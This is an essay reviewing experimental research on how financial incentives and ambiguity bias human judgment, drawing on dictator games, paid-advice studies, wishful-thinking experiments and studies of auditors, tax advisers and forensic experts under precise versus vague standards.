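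Regner also cites Haisley and Weber (2010), who found that people use ambiguity about the consequences of their choice to justify giving less. In these experiments, "ambiguity" has the narrow sense of unknown odds, while "risk" means the odds are known. Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2020), in *Ambiguity and excuse-driven behavior in charitable giving*, compared the two and found that people used both as excuses to a similar extent. This suggests that precise odds may not remove the temptation to make excuses. If a consultant reports a 10% chance of failure, a client who wants to go ahead can still decide that 10% is acceptable.

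### Vague standards of fairness

In the experiments described so far, people knew what would be fair but were unsure about the facts. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Konow (2000) in which the standard of fairness was open to interpretation. Pairs of participants each stuffed ten envelopes, but one of them, the dictator, arbitrarily received a higher rate per envelope. The dictator then divided the pair's total earnings. An equal split seems fair because both did the same work, but someone could argue that each person should get what they had earned. Dictators kept 59% of the total on average.

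Konow then asked the same dictators to divide money between two strangers who had been in exactly the same position. The dictators had nothing to gain this time, but they still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. People who had not gone through the first round split the money equally. Of the dictators whose choices fit the theory, 39% showed this bias. They seem to have convinced themselves of a principle that suited them and then applied it sincerely to other people. Spiekermann notes that they may instead have identified with the stranger who was in their old position.

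This result comes closer to professional judgment than the hidden-information game does, because a financial interest changed what people considered right, and the change lasted after the interest was gone. In another experiment that Spiekermann describes, Bicchieri and Chavez (2013) let one player offer another an equal split of $10, an $8–$2 split in their own favour, or a coin toss between the two. Almost everyone agreed on whether the first two options were fair, but 81% of the people making the offers thought the coin toss was fair, compared with 51% of the people receiving them. The two groups disagreed mainly about the option whose fairness was open to argument, as the claim about ambiguity predicts. Some of the players may just have been defending their choices, though.

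### How far the results carry over

The sums in most of these experiments are tiny. A selfish dictator gains a dollar, or ten cents in most of Exley and Kessler's online studies. When Exley and Kessler raised the online payoffs tenfold, people avoided the information about as often as before, but $6 is very little compared with an audit fee. The evidence on larger sums is mixed. Spiekermann describes a study by Ockenfels and Werner (2012) in which 701 members of the German public said how they would divide either €1,000 or €3,000, knowing that one randomly chosen pair would receive real money. A small share of people with €3,000 used the recipient's uncertainty as an excuse to give less. When the recipient would not learn which sum was being divided, 7.6% gave exactly €500, as if they were fairly splitting €1,000, compared with 2.6% when the recipient would learn it.

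Participants in the main experiments were mostly students and online workers in the United States and Germany. Grossman and Hua cite evidence that people in other cultures also avoid information, but given the null results from Norway, the effect may not be equally strong everywhere. Students also lack a professional's training, reputation and legal duties, and it isn't clear whether these would reduce the bias or just provide better excuses.

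A bigger problem is that the main game measures generosity, not belief. A dictator who doesn't click can judge the odds correctly and still take the extra dollar, like the person in Grossman and van der Weele's model.

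## Experiments on paid advice, vague evidence and delayed feedback

Many professionals give advice that affects their own pay, but few divide money with a stranger. In experiments on paid advice, people judge what would be best for a client, so the results can show whether a financial interest changes what people think as well as what they are willing to take. Other experiments vary how vague the evidence is, or whether people expect to find out if they were right. In most of these, nobody is paid to reach a particular conclusion, so they are better evidence about ambiguity than about money.

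### Learning about a commission before or after judging

In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them $1 if they recommended investment A. A was equally likely to pay the client $2 or $4. In the first version of the experiment, investment B was equally likely to pay $1 or $7. Some advisers learned about the commission before evaluating the investments and others afterwards, but all knew about it before making a recommendation. An adviser who only wanted the commission would recommend A in either case.

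B pays $4 on average and A pays $3. But A never pays less than $2, so an adviser could honestly recommend it to a client who can't afford a bad result. More than 60% of the advisers who knew about the commission from the start recommended A, compared with 33% of those who learned about it later.

Gneezy and colleagues then made A harder to defend by improving B:

| What B pays | Best argument for A | Recommended A, commission learned before judging | Recommended A, commission learned after judging |
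|---|---|---|---|
| $1 or $7 | Its worst payment is higher | Over 60% | 33% |
| $2 or $6 | Its payments vary less | 53% | 25% |
| $5 or $7 | None | About 30% | About 30% |

The argument for A in the second row is very weak. B's worst payment is as good as A's and its best payment is $2 higher, so a client who prefers more money should choose B. But an adviser can still tell themselves that A is the steadier investment, and that was enough for the bias to persist. The order of information made a difference of 28 percentage points, about as much as in the first row. It made no difference in the third row, where even A's best payment is lower than B's worst.

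Bazerman and colleagues expected this pattern in accounting, where they thought a little ambiguity would do as much damage as a lot. It also fits the idea that people bias their advice as far as they can justify, but no further. If advisers' discomfort had grown steadily as the argument for A got weaker, the effect should have shrunk between the first row and the second.

The missing excuse seems to explain the third row better than the greater harm to the client does. Recommending A costs the client an average of $1 in the first two rows and $3 in the third, so advisers may have held back because the harm was greater. But then the advisers who learned about the commission late should also have recommended A less often in the third row, and they did not. Greater harm might still make it harder for people to deceive themselves.

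The roughly 30% of advisers who recommended A in the third row can't plausibly have thought it was better for the client. They either knowingly recommended the worse investment to earn the dollar or paid little attention. The difference between the two orders excludes these people and measures only the additional advisers who recommended A when they could judge the investments with the commission in mind. In the second row, that group was about as large as the group who recommended A in either order, so sincere bias seems to have mattered about as much as deliberate bias.

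*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) is the published version of the experiments in which advisers saw one draw from an uncertain product. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found a similar effect when they randomly assigned advisers to see either the commission or the draw first. When the commission conflicted with the client's interest, 79% of advisers who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. When there was no conflict, the figures were 89% and 86%, not a significant difference.

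The estimate of 17 points is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 6 to 28, because only 213 advisers in that experiment faced a conflict. A much larger experiment by the same researchers suggests a smaller effect. Advisers said whether they wanted to see the commission first, and the computer sometimes overruled them. Among advisers with the same preference, those who saw the commission first were 9 to 10 points more likely to recommend the product that paid them.

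Most of the self-serving advice also persisted when the order changed. Even when advisers judged the draw before learning about the commission, 62% recommended the product that paid them. Some of them may have been confused or cautious, since 16% of advisers recommended the other product even when both the draw and the commission favoured the uncertain one.

In another version, advisers saw the draw and the commission on the same screen and behaved much like those who had seen the commission first. Showing the fee and the evidence together would therefore probably not help, so an organisation that wants unbiased first impressions would have to withhold information about pay until the expert has formed a view.

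The standard commission was only 15 cents. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also tried payoffs 10 and 100 times as large and found no significant change in the effect of the order. But these groups had 275 and 110 advisers, which may have been too few to detect a moderate change.

The advisers' stated beliefs fit less well with the idea that they had convinced themselves their advice was right. After a draw of $0, the correct probability that the uncertain product was the bad version was 75%. The published estimates imply that advisers put it at about 58% on average when the draw conflicted with their commission and about 60% when it did not. They underreacted to the evidence in both cases, and the self-serving part of the error was only about 2 percentage points.

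Underreaction on this scale makes selfish advice seem less harmful to the client. At 75%, recommending the uncertain product costs the client an average of 20 cents. At 58%, the cost seems to be about 7 cents, less than half of the adviser's commission. But at 60% it would still seem to be only about 8 cents, so most of the reduction comes from general inattention and very little from the financial interest. Advisers may have distorted another belief that Saccardo and Serra-Garcia did not measure, such as how wrong it would be to take the commission.

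The distortion also depended on which product carried the commission. There was weak evidence that advisers discounted a $0 draw when the commission was on the uncertain product, and no clear evidence that they discounted a $2 draw when it was on the product with known odds. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest that advisers in the second case had a different excuse, because they could recommend the product with known odds as the safe choice. Experts who can already justify a recommendation in this way may not need to misread the evidence.

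### Whether advisers protect their own judgment

If seeing the commission early makes advice worse, a conscientious adviser might choose to see the draw before the commission. When the choice was free, 45% of online participants did so, as did 55% of 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law, although the researchers could not verify their jobs. When seeing the draw first cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, 30% of online participants chose it.

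Many of these people seem to have chosen the order deliberately. Among those who asked to see the draw first, 53% of the professionals and 41% of the others said they wanted to limit bias. Among those who asked to see the commission first, only 7% of the professionals and 5% of the others gave that reason, and 36% said they were interested in the commission. Few people in either group said they didn't care about the order.

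Some participants later gave advice on different products and could choose not to learn about their commission until they had made a recommendation. Waiting is a stronger safeguard than seeing the draw first, because the adviser can't change the recommendation to earn the commission. About 55% of those who had wanted to see the draw first chose to wait, compared with about 31% of those who had wanted to see the commission first.

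Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also tested whether people who wanted to see the commission first were motivated by money. When they cut the commission from 15 cents to 1 cent, the share who paid 5 cents to see it first fell from 41% to 13%. This fits the theory that people seek out the chance to be biased when they can profit from it, but the test is weak because nobody can profit by paying 5 cents for a better chance at 1 cent. The 13% may be more informative, as a rough estimate of how many people chose that order out of curiosity or carelessness. Doubling the commission from 15 to 30 cents raised the share only from 41% to 44%, which was not significant.

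In a cleaner test, 498 people chose whether an adviser would see the draw or the commission first. Some earned money if the adviser recommended the product that paid a commission, and others if the adviser recommended the better product for the client. The second group more often had the adviser see the draw first. The participants never saw the draw or the commission themselves, so curiosity can't explain their choice, and at least some of them must have anticipated that the order would affect the advice.

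Advisers who asked to see the draw first but were shown the commission first were 9 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who asked to see the draw first and did. Wanting to be fair did not protect them, so an organisation that relies on its experts' good intentions would miss this effect. A voluntary scheme would also fall short, because 45% of the professionals would not have joined it, and the advisers who chose to see the commission first, and did, gave the most self-serving advice.

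### Vague feedback about one's own performance

In the advice experiments, the ambiguity came from the products. People can also be vague with themselves about their own behaviour. Suppose someone worried about their heart breathes slowly before measuring their pulse, then feels reassured by the low reading. To feel reassured, they have to overlook that the slow breathing helped lower their pulse, which makes the reading weaker evidence of good health than it seems.

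Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, studied this kind of self-deception in four experiments. They asked participants to follow dots as quickly as they could, and told some that going fast was a sign of above-average intelligence and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. People who just followed the instruction would go equally fast in both groups, while those who wanted to think of themselves as intelligent would have a reason to go faster in the first group and slower in the second.

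The researchers also gave participants feedback on their performance, either as precise values or in vague terms. Self-deception appeared only when the feedback was vague, regardless of how much it revealed about the person.

These experiments come close to testing ambiguity directly, because the researchers kept the motive the same and changed only the precision of the feedback. The result suggests that an exact number limits self-deception even if nobody else checks it. A consultant who wants to believe they studied a client's accounts thoroughly may find this easy if they remember spending "most of the week" on them, and harder if a timesheet shows six hours. But the motive in the experiments was pride, so they can't show whether exact feedback would work as well on somebody who stood to lose a fee.

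### Ambiguous evidence and wishful thinking

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) varied how clear the evidence was across five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first, a striped pattern appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and participants had to identify whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one direction, the threatening one, they had a one-in-three chance of getting a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds.

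Participants earned money for accuracy, and the shock depended on the actual pattern, not on their answer, so a wrong answer could gain them only a few seconds of comfort. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones. A participant who identified 80% of the harmless patterns and 70% of the threatening ones, for example, would score 10 points. The threatening direction changed during the experiment, so a habit of answering "left" could not produce this result.

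Engelmann and colleagues found that participants identified patterns less accurately when the patterns were linked to a shock than when they were not. This gap in accuracy was larger when the patterns' tilt was harder to see. Later experiments that used different visual tasks and replaced the shock with a loss of money had the same results. Wishful thinking stayed high in the later rounds of the experiments, so practice did not remove it.

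Their model gives a reason to expect this. It predicts that the amount of wishful thinking, *W*, will be

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here *Z* is how bad the shock is, *q* is its probability if the pattern is threatening, and σ is how much the person suffers from dreading it. *M* is the prize for accuracy. λ is how mentally hard it is to believe something other than what the evidence suggests, and it is higher when the evidence is clear.

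Suppose the numerator and *M* both equal 1. If λ is 4.5 for a clear pattern and 2 for a blurred one, wishful thinking is 0.1 for the clear pattern and 0.2 for the blurred one. Doubling *Z* raises these to 0.2 and 0.4, so a stronger motive adds twice as much bias when the evidence is blurred. People expect the same kind of interaction between pay and ambiguity. A bigger prize for accuracy should reduce wishful thinking. If *M* rises from 1 to 6, wishful thinking about the blurred pattern falls by half.

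The experiments confirmed the prediction about ambiguity but gave much less support to the predictions about motives. Participants felt more anxious when they could lose £5 than when they could lose 10 pence, but their wishful thinking did not change significantly. In the first three experiments, making the prize for accuracy up to 200 times as large also failed to reduce wishful thinking. Participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but they were no more accurate. Once they had any reason to favor a conclusion, they seem to have favored it about as much as the evidence allowed, much like the advisers who needed only a weak argument to recommend investment A.

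Engelmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier prizes had failed to reduce wishful thinking because extra effort doesn't help when a pattern only flashes past. In the fourth experiment, participants saw 100 red and blue dots and had up to 40 seconds to decide which colour was more common. The majority colour had between 51 and 54 dots, so a quick glance was unreliable, but participants could count the dots if they made the effort. This time a larger prize did reduce wishful thinking, specifically among participants who worked harder for it and became more accurate. The prize seems to have worked by leading people to make the evidence less ambiguous.

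Other evidence on accuracy pay is mixed, and some of it fits this explanation. Engelmann and colleagues cite a study by Simmons and Massey (2012) in which payments of up to $50 did not correct football fans' excessive optimism about their own team. Fans can't resolve their uncertainty about a future match by concentrating. Similarly, an accuracy bonus might improve an auditor's count of warehouse stock but do little for their forecast of a start-up's growth. This explanation would also account for why Moore and colleagues' agents still gave slanted valuations when they could earn a bonus for accuracy, since more effort would not have revealed the experts' figure.

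The fifth experiment limits what these results can show about pay. Engelmann and colleagues had 600 people do a version of the task in which the money at stake was presented as either a possible loss or a possible gain. Participants again showed wishful thinking when they faced a loss, but not when they faced a gain, where they were if anything too pessimistic. Earlier laboratory studies of wishful thinking, which mostly offered people gains, also produced mixed results.

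A commission is a gain, so these experiments provide no evidence that the prospect of earning one makes people see ambiguous evidence more favourably. They may be more relevant to an auditor who fears losing an important client, but the comparison is loose. The auditor can keep the client by reaching a favourable conclusion, while nobody in the experiments could avoid a loss by giving a particular answer. The result for gains also doesn't contradict the experiments on paid advice, because advisers earned their commission by recommending a product. That gave them a practical reason to find it attractive, whether or not the belief comforted them.

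### Expecting to learn the truth

People might also be more careful about what they believe if they expect to find out soon whether they were right. Drobner (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, tested this with 200 people who took a short intelligence test in groups of four. They estimated their chances of having come first, second, third or last. Half of them then heard that they would learn their true rank by the end of the experiment, and the other half heard that they never would. Next, everyone learned whether they had scored higher or lower than one randomly chosen member of their group, and estimated their chances again. They could earn money for accurate estimates.

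Drobner compared the changes in people's estimates with the changes the news justified. In the table, 1 means people responded fully to differences in the strength of the news, and 0 means they did not respond to them.

| What people expected | Response to good news | Response to bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Never to learn their rank | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| To learn their rank soon | 0.53 | 0.65 |

People who expected to learn their rank responded about equally to good and bad news. Those who did not expect to learn it responded much more closely to good news than to bad news, and the difference was significant. They also seemed to change their minds about the test's value, since they rated it as more important for their studies and career after good news than after bad news. People who expected to learn their rank did not do this.

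The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. People lowered their estimates after bad news by about a third of a rank on average, so the figure of 0.08 doesn't mean that they ignored it. But they lowered them by a similar amount whether the news should have mattered a little or a lot. Their final estimates were slightly more optimistic than their evidence justified, but the difference was not statistically significant.

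The claim that expecting to learn the truth matters also depends on comparing the two rows. The gap between good and bad news is 0.59 in the first row and −0.12 in the second, a difference of about 0.70. Based on Drobner's standard errors, this difference is about 1.8 times its own standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reanalysed the data. They reproduced the original results and found no coding errors, but 87 of the 200 participants had given some probability to a rank that the news they received had ruled out. Someone who learns that they beat another member of their group can't have come last, and someone who learns that they lost to another member can't have come first.

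When Batmanov and Grigoryeva excluded these people, the gap between good and bad news among those who never expected to learn their rank fell from 0.59 to 0.30 and was no longer significant. The effect on how important people considered the test was no longer significant either. They do not think this invalidates the original findings, because only 59 people remained in that half of the experiment. But a smaller sample would mainly make the estimate less precise, and here the estimate itself fell by about half, so some of the apparent optimism may have been confusion.

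Drobner also looked for the pattern in earlier research. In 14 of 15 studies from psychology and neuroscience, people responded more to good news than to bad. The questions were typically about future events such as getting a disease, so participants could not learn the answers during the experiment. Eight economics studies of people's beliefs about their performance on a task had mixed results. In the only one of the eight where researchers explicitly promised to reveal the answer, people were too pessimistic.

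This comparison fits Drobner's theory, but the two groups of studies differed in many other ways. For instance, the economists usually paid participants for accurate estimates and the psychologists did not. Engelmann and colleagues also note that, according to critics, people who weighed the evidence correctly could have produced some of the psychologists' results.

The usual argument for feedback is that people learn from their mistakes. Drobner's idea adds that an expert who expects feedback soon might judge more carefully before it arrives, because there is little point in enjoying a flattering belief that could soon be disproved. However, Drobner tested only learning the truth almost immediately and never learning it. Many professionals are somewhere in between, such as a stock analyst who forecasts a company's profits five years ahead. The experiment can't show whether such distant feedback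 works more like prompt feedback or more like none. Drobner also didn't pay anyone to hold a flattering belief, so the experiment doesn't show how much prompt feedback would reduce the bias caused by a commission.

Prompt feedback may correct beliefs only temporarily. Drobner describes an experiment by Zimmermann (2020) in which people who learned how they had done on an intelligence test at first responded about equally to good and bad news. Later their beliefs became too optimistic, apparently because they suppressed the bad news. Measuring beliefs only right after the feedback would have missed this bias.

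Engelmann and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that paying for accuracy can reduce biased recall. Memory may be like the dots in this respect, since people who try harder can often remember more. A written record would make that effort unnecessary. A loan officer who remembers repaid loans better than defaults will overestimate their own judgment, but a list of every loan they approved would show the defaults as clearly as the repaid loans.

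## Experiments with auditors, tax advisers and forensic experts

Unlike most participants in the experiments described so far, auditors can lose a licence or a client. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, asked experienced auditors whether a client could use an aggressive reporting method, meaning one that slants the accounts the way management wants. The answer depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated", a phrase in US accounting standards that leaves a lot to judgment.

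Some of the auditors read about a client that posed a moderate risk of lawsuits and damage to the auditor's reputation, and the rest read about a high-risk client. Auditors have a reason to be lenient with a moderate-risk client, since they want to keep it, but approving a high-risk client's generous accounts could cost them far more than the fee. The auditors with the moderate-risk client allowed the aggressive method, while those with the high-risk client required a conservative one. Both groups interpreted "reasonably estimated" in a way that justified their decision.

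Hackenbrack and Nelson also varied the accounting standard, and their results make it unlikely that the auditors' caution towards a risky client was simply good judgment about figures that may be less reliable. For example, one rule requires a company that will probably lose a lawsuit to record the loss if it can reasonably estimate it. Another lets a shop record its sales at once only if it can reasonably estimate how many goods customers will return. An auditor who distrusts the client's figures should doubt both estimates, whereas one who wants cautious accounts should accept the estimate of the loss, so that the loss is recorded, and reject the estimate of returns, so that the revenue is not. The auditors' interpretations followed the second pattern.

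An auditor's financial interest therefore doesn't always favour the client. Lawsuits cost auditors money too, and they could interpret the vague phrase for or against the client. However, every auditor in the experiment worked with the same phrase, so the result can't show how much an exact one would have restrained them. They may also have decided first and then interpreted the phrase to defend their decision.

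*Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) reviews other experiments in which incentives changed how auditors saw the evidence. Beeler and Hunton asked audit partners to judge whether a client was likely to stay in business. Partners who needed to keep the client, because they had charged a low first fee or hoped to sell it other services, rated the same evidence as more reassuring. Wilks found that audit managers tended to agree with a partner's early opinion, especially if they heard it before evaluating the evidence. Gneezy and colleagues found a similar order effect in advisers, so professional training doesn't seem to remove it.

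### Clear and vague rules compared

Other experiments included clear cases as well as vague ones. Trompeter (1994), one of the studies in Nelson's review, gave audit partners three cases. In one, about the value of securities with a market price, the rules clearly prohibited the client's preferred treatment. In the other two, about possible future losses, the client's position was wrong but arguable. Partners were more likely to let the client report higher income in the arguable cases.

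Companies like to label a loss "extraordinary" because investors may then ignore it. In an experiment by Hronsky and Houghton (2001), Australian auditors with an average of five years' experience were less likely to allow the label under a new standard that explicitly required the item to be nonrecurring than under the old one. Salterio and Koonce (1997) instead varied the precedents. Auditors tended to require a treatment when all the precedents favoured it, but to let the client choose a more aggressive one when the precedents were mixed.

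These results fit the claim that ambiguity lets incentives bias judgment, but one experiment does not. Libby and Kinney (2000) asked audit managers about errors that were small in money terms, some matters of opinion and others matters of fact. When correcting the error would have made an important difference to the client, the managers did not insist on correcting either kind, perhaps because they could call both too small to matter. If so, the standard for what counts as important was ambiguous even when the error was clear.

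### From the rule to the evidence

Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) ran two experiments with tax practitioners to test whether replacing vague rules with more exact ones would keep professionals from favouring their clients. Some practitioners worked under a standard that described in words how well supported a client's tax position had to be. Others worked under a stricter threshold, stated as a number.

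When the standard was verbal, the practitioners interpreted its wording generously. The numerical standard prevented this, so they interpreted the evidence generously instead, and their decisions were just as aggressive. Nelson writes that precise standards are less effective when there is latitude in interpreting the evidence.

Suppose an adviser honestly thinks a deduction has a 25% chance of surviving a challenge in court. If the rule requires "reasonable support", the adviser can approve the client's deduction by deciding that 25% is reasonable. If the rule requires a one-in-three chance, the adviser can still approve it by rereading the same court decisions and raising the estimate to 35%.

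The rule was both stricter and more exact, yet it had no effect, possibly because the practitioners had more leeway than they needed. For example, an adviser might be able to stretch the rule by up to 10 percentage points and the evidence by up to another 10, when a client's position falls only 8 points short. Before the reform, the adviser could close the gap by stretching either one. Afterwards, the adviser could still close it by stretching the evidence. The reform would stop only positions that fall between 10 and 20 points short, because those need both kinds of stretching. An experiment that used cases with small gaps would therefore find no benefit, even though the reform might help with more extreme ones.

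This could also explain why clear rules seemed to work better in Trompeter's experiment. A security with a market price has an exact standard and clear evidence, so the partners had no other ambiguity to use. But the three cases differed in other ways too, and the partners may just have known the rules on securities better.

Expertise can make the problem worse. Marchant and colleagues (1993) asked students and experienced tax preparers whether a court would allow a questionable deduction. The experienced preparers were more likely to rely on a precedent that supported the client but had little in common with the client's situation. Someone who knows many precedents has more to choose from. Hsee's theory of elastic justification would predict a similar effect for any uncertain evidence.

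Even when the rule and the evidence leave little room for judgment, the process of justifying a decision can create some. Kennedy and colleagues (1997) found that auditors considered a reporting choice more justifiable if they had consulted another partner about it, however aggressive the choice was and whether or not they had followed the partner's advice. A firm that requires a second opinion may therefore get better-documented decisions that are no less biased.

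Replacing words with numbers doesn't always make a rule more exact. Audit managers disagree widely about what "probable" means, but people also struggle to estimate numerical probabilities. Some studies in Nelson's review found that auditors agreed more about risk when they used numbers, and others found more agreement when they used phrases. A threshold such as "more than 50% likely" is the same for everyone, but it doesn't give them an agreed way to tell whether a case meets it.

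A numerical threshold constrains judgment better when people can calculate the quantity they are comparing with it. Under the US lease standard in Nelson's review, a company had to record a lease as an asset and a debt if the lease covered at least 75% of the property's estimated economic life. Anyone can check the percentage, but the company still has some room in estimating how long the property will last. If it estimates that a machine will last nine years, a seven-year lease covers 78% of the machine's life and has to be recorded. If it estimates nine and a half years, the lease covers 74% and is not recorded.

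Anyone who tightens a rule to prevent bias therefore also has to consider how people will establish the facts it applies to. The same is true of a threshold for dangerous abilities in AI models, because a developer with an exact threshold may still choose the tests. Besides improving a rule's wording, tax authorities could publish the precedents that count or have somebody with no stake in the outcome assess the evidence.

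### When vague standards make people more careful

The most direct evidence against the claim about ambiguity comes from the people who prepare company accounts. In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked chief financial officers how they would report a hypothetical lease. Some applied a precise standard with detailed rules, and others applied a less precise one based on general principles. The aggressive choice was to keep the lease off the balance sheet, which makes a company look less indebted.

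The officers were less likely to report aggressively under the less precise standard, and agreed with each other more. The greater agreement is also surprising, because people usually expect vague rules to produce more varied answers. If the officers all saw that the lease was really a purchase on credit, a general principle may have led them to the same answer, while detailed rules let some of them avoid that answer.

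According to Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), the study involved nearly 100 US financial executives, who reported less aggressively because they worried that others would second-guess them and that regulators or courts would impose costs. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, a later paper on the same question, concludes that existing evidence doesn't show that leaving less room for judgment reduces the opportunity to manage earnings. That conclusion is too strong. It fits the finding by Agoglia and colleagues, but in experiments by Trompeter and by Hronsky and Houghton, auditors were stricter when the rules were clearer.

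One possible reason for the difference is that auditors and financial officers have different jobs. An auditor has to persuade a paying client to change its accounts, and a clear rule makes this easier. In a survey of 93 audit partners by Gibbins and colleagues (2001), the partners said that unambiguous standards gave them more power in negotiations. Clarity also affects how much support auditors get from the client's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts. Knapp (1987) found that committee members were more likely to back the auditor in a dispute about a mandatory disclosure than in one about whether an item was important enough to matter. *Audit Committee Support for Auditors* reports that members gave auditors more support when the disputed item could be measured precisely.

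A financial officer, by contrast, doesn't need a rule to win an argument with a client, but can use a precise one as a defence.

The two groups also responded differently to a strong audit committee. Agoglia and colleagues found that a strong committee made financial officers less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the vague one. In an experiment by Ng and Tan (2002), auditors were more likely to accept aggressive accounting when there was no authoritative guidance and the client's audit committee was weak. It seems that officers were already cautious under the vague standard, so the committee had little aggressiveness to reduce, while auditors without a clear rule needed its support.

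### Safe harbours and second-guessing

A precise rule might encourage aggressive reporting for two main reasons. One is that it creates a safe harbour, a set of conditions that protects anyone who meets them. A company that wants to keep a lease off its books under the 75% rule can sign one for 74% of the property's life. The other is that people under a vague rule report more cautiously because they fear someone will later reject their interpretation.

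The safe-harbour explanation predicts that precise rules will fail mainly when clients can rearrange a deal to satisfy them. To check this, we can use a survey by Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in which 253 audit managers and partners described 515 occasions when they believed a client had tried to manage its earnings. The table shows the share of these attempts that the auditors made the client correct, using figures from Nelson's review. A client "structured" a deal if it changed the terms or timing of a real transaction instead of just making a convenient estimate.

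| Standard | Client did not structure the deal | Client structured the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise | 39% (115 of 292) | 33% (7 of 21) |
| Precise | 62% (97 of 156) | 15% (7 of 46) |

Auditors corrected 23 percentage points more of the attempts under precise standards than under imprecise ones when clients had not structured the deal, but 18 points fewer when clients had. Clients also structured deals more often under precise standards, in 23% of attempts compared with 7%. These results fit the safe-harbour explanation.

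The 18-point difference could be due to chance, since one of the two groups contains only 21 attempts. The survey also relied on the auditors' memories and on their opinion of what the client was trying to do. If some clients structured their deals so well that the auditors suspected nothing, precise rules were less effective than the table suggests.

Even so, auditors corrected more of the attempts overall under precise standards (51%) than under imprecise ones (39%), because most clients had not structured their deals. Some clients apparently didn't know the rule existed. A precise rule may therefore work better against careless clients than against determined ones with good lawyers.

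Fear of second-guessing is harder to test. To see how it might work, suppose keeping a lease off the books is worth $1 million to a company, and a successful challenge would cost it $5 million. If a precise rule makes a challenge impossible, the company gains $1 million. If a vague rule creates a 30% chance of a successful challenge, the expected cost is $1.5 million and the company should record the lease. The simple model of a lying valuer assumed the opposite, that a wide range of honest opinion makes an exaggeration harder to punish.

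*Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards?* reports an experiment with jurors that varied the precision of the standard and how aggressive the client's accounts were. When the auditor had allowed aggressive accounts, jurors second-guessed the auditor less under the imprecise standard than under the precise one. The imprecise standard led to more second-guessing only when the accounts were conservative. Auditors may really fear being second-guessed under an imprecise standard, but jurors were more lenient in the situation where that fear is supposed to keep auditors honest.

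The executives' fear could still be rational, because the jurors were judging auditors, and regulators might treat executives more harshly. But the caution that Agoglia and colleagues found might not last. If executives learned from a series of verdicts that courts tolerate aggressive interpretations of vague rules, they would have less reason to hold back.

The earnings-management survey doesn't suggest that vague standards deterred many clients either. More than half of the attempts involved an imprecise standard and no structuring, and auditors let 61% of those stand. They often explained that the matter was subjective and they couldn't prove the client wrong. But the survey covered only attempts, so it missed any managers who were too worried to make one and isn't strong evidence against deterrence.

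Uncertainty can also make professionals more careful when the rule stays the same. In an experiment by Nelson and Kinney (1997), auditors reported possible losses more conservatively when the probabilities were ambiguous than when they were precise. Zimbelman and Waller (1999) found a similar effect among students playing auditors in experimental games. An auditor who doesn't know the odds may prefer to assume the worst if the penalty for missing a loss is large.

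Nelson concludes that standards should be vague enough to offer no safe harbour and that regulators should enforce them vigorously. Vague standards leave professionals room to follow their incentives, and enforcement gives them an incentive to be accurate or cautious. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the plan needs both parts. If a regulator removes bright-line rules and then rarely investigates, the fee may be the only strong incentive left. Vague rules could also make professionals too cautious, as the auditors with the high-risk client were, and accounts that hide good news can mislead investors too.

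### Extra checks that can backfire

A regulator might ask professionals to think harder about quality instead of rewriting the rule. Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003), in *The Effect of Quality Assessment and Directional Goal Commitment*, found that requiring auditors to assess the quality of a client's accounting method could backfire by making them more willing to accept the method the client preferred.

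"Directional goal commitment" is how determined someone is to reach a particular conclusion. If auditors reason as Kunda described, those who hope to approve the client's method could use the assessment to collect reasons to do so. Extra thought helps undecided people, but it can also help people with a strong preference build a better case for it.

Honest behaviour in one part of the job can also lead to leniency in another. Bucaro and Estep (2022) found that auditors accepted more aggressive accounts after reporting a serious flaw in the client's financial controls than after reporting none, even though such a flaw is a reason to trust the accounts less. Bucaro and Estep attribute this to psychological licensing, in which people who have just done the right thing feel entitled to be lenient. In a second experiment, reminding auditors of the goal of audit quality reduced the effect.

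In the dissertation *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, Zhou also got better results from motivation than from rules. Drawing auditors' attention to what they found rewarding in the work itself seemed a promising way to reduce the influence of incentives. Zhou found no evidence that holding auditors accountable to auditing standards reduced the effect of incentives on how they evaluated information.

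The effect of accountability may depend on what people think the person they answer to wants. Several studies in Nelson's review found that auditors searched for and weighed evidence in a biased way when they had to justify themselves to someone whose preferences they knew. When they had to justify the accuracy of their decisions, they documented more relevant information and analysed the figures better. Having to report to a boss who wants to keep the client could therefore make an auditor more biased.

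### One expert, two instruments

Forensic psychologists often score the same offender on two instruments that differ in how much judgment they allow. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) requires a clinician to rate personality traits such as a lack of remorse. The Static-99R estimates the risk that a sex offender will offend again, mostly by adding up points for facts in the records, such as previous convictions.

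In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files and score the offenders on two risk-assessment instruments. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores than the defence group, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations.

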